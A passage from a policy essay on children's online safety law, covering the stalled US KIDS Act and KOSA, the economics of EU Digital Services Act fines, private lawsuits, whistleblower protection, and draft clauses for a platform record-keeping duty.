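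On June 29, 2026, the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a package that included a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care (EDUCAUSE Review, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026). Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote the Senate bill, called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (*Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved its own version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

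The chambers also differ on when a platform should count as knowing that a user is a minor, according to Children and Screens' *Policy Update July 2026* (2026). The White House offered to support the Senate's bill in return for overriding some state laws on artificial intelligence. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that officials disagreed among themselves about how far the override should go. No agreed text appears to have emerged since August. Any bill not passed by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced.

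A duty to keep exposure records would avoid the dispute over the duty of care because it does not require anyone to define harm. It might therefore be easier to pass, though a party that expects lawsuits will expect them here too. States need not wait for Congress, since the House bill would leave stricter state laws in place, according to The Record, and state legislators already have KGI's model bill to work from.

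### When it pays to disobey

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if

g × T > p × F

where g is what it gains each year by breaking the rule, T is the number of years before it is punished, p is the chance of punishment and F is the fine.

Suppose a platform earns €10 billion a year. Keeping exposure records would cost it €50 million a year, and its managers fear that the records would also lead to lawsuits and feed changes costing another €100 million a year. It therefore saves €150 million a year by not keeping them. The first column of results is for a broad duty, such as reducing risks, and the largest fine that the Digital Services Act allows, 6% of worldwide turnover. The second is for a duty to send the regulator a file every day, which makes a breach obvious, and a fine of only 1%.

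| | Broad duty | Daily duty |
|---|---|---|
| Time before punishment | 3 years | 3 months |
| Gain by then | €450 million | €37.5 million |
| Fine | €600 million | €100 million |
| Chance of the fine | 50% | 95% |
| Expected fine | €300 million | €95 million |
| Result of disobeying | Gains €150 million | Loses €57.5 million |

All the figures except the 6% are invented, though three years is realistic given the case against X. With a broad duty, the platform gains even if it expects the maximum fine. The fine would have to be €900 million to remove the gain, which is more than the Act allows. The platform does a little better than the table shows, because a fine paid in three years costs less than one paid today, but the calculation also leaves out legal fees and damage to its reputation.

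At least one company has compared its income from a harmful practice with the likely penalty. In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam advertisements. According to one from 2024, Meta earned an estimated $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. Its turnover in 2024 was $164.5 billion, so the largest possible EU fine would have been about $9.9 billion, or 17 months of that income. However, the income was worldwide, and the EU can fine a company only for what happened in the EU.

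### Comparing enforcement designs

Public fines come late, and officials have so far kept them low. The three fines under the Digital Services Act total €870 million, or about $1 billion. Meta's settlement with the American states is 17 times as much, though it dealt with harm to children, and the first two EU fines mostly concerned other matters. The Commission considered the early stage of enforcement when it set AliExpress's fine, so later fines may be higher.

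A periodic penalty grows for as long as the breach lasts. The European Parliament and Council let the Commission charge up to 5% of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. For the invented platform, that is about €1.4 million a day, while it gains €0.4 million a day by disobeying, so it would soon comply. But the Commission can generally charge this penalty only after it has found a breach and the company has ignored the decision, and the Commission's published list of steps does not yet include one. The penalty would work better if it ran from the day the breach began. At 3%, it would cost the platform €300 million a year, so disobeying would pay only if the platform thought its chance of being caught was below one half.

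Since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), federal regulators in the United States may have to prove some kinds of cases to a jury before they can collect a civil penalty.

Private lawsuits can enforce the law even when a regulator lacks the budget or political courage to do so. KGI's bill would let each user claim $5,000 per violation, plus $7,000 in punitive damages if the company broke the law knowingly or recklessly, and would make the company pay the user's legal fees. In a state with 5 million users, a single violation affecting all of them would cost the company $25 billion before any punitive damages. If each unrecorded video counted as a violation, a user shown 300 such videos in a day could claim $1.5 million for that day.

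An Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans similarly lets people claim $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation, which the restaurant chain White Castle said could cost it more than $17 billion. Legislators then limited each person to one award. Drafters should include such a limit from the start, because judges and legislators tend to weaken laws that could bankrupt companies.

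Private suits are less certain in Europe. An Amsterdam court has ruled on a digital rights group's complaint under the Digital Services Act, but the EU's courts have not settled whether individuals can generally sue under it.

Users cannot know that a record is missing until they ask for it, which makes it hard to sue over missing records. A simpler incentive to keep them would be a rule that if a family sues and the platform has not kept the record of what their child was shown, the judge presumes that the record would have supported the family. The platform would then gain nothing by losing damaging records.

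People who find breaches also need protection. Boutopoulou's taskforce proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who follow the rules when automatically collecting public posts. AlgorithmWatch's volunteers used add-ons to record their own feeds, so the protection should cover add-ons too. The law should also make a company that sues over protected research pay the researchers' legal costs, because those costs can ruin a small organisation even if it wins.

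Whistleblowers matter more here than in most areas, because a digital fingerprint cannot reveal rows that were false from the start, while an engineer who worked on the software might know about them. Engineers who speak up take a serious risk. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, under a contract she had signed when she left. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which can make up for a lost career.

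The model clause could end as follows:

23. Platforms must keep records from six months after this law takes effect, even if the regulator has not yet approved the codes. Until it does, they must use their own codes and supply a key.
24. A platform that fails to keep a complete record, or to send a day's fingerprint, must pay 3% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day from the start of the breach until it ends. A court may reduce this if the platform reported an honest mistake itself.
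25. Each platform must pay the regulator a yearly fee based on its number of users.
26. Users may claim $500 for each year in which a platform did not keep their record. If a record is missing in a lawsuit about what the platform showed someone, the court must presume that it would have supported that person, unless the platform proves otherwise.
27. A platform may not sue people, or close their accounts, for collecting public posts or consenting volunteers' feeds for research that protects privacy.
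28. No contract may stop an employee from reporting a breach to the regulator. The regulator must pay the employee at least 10% of any penalty that results.

Under paragraph 24, the hypothetical platform would owe about €820,000 if a server failure lost one day of records, unless it reported the failure itself. Under paragraph 23, which deals with late regulators, the Dutch delay would have postponed enforcement but not the duty to keep records, and the daily penalty would have been adding up in the meantime.
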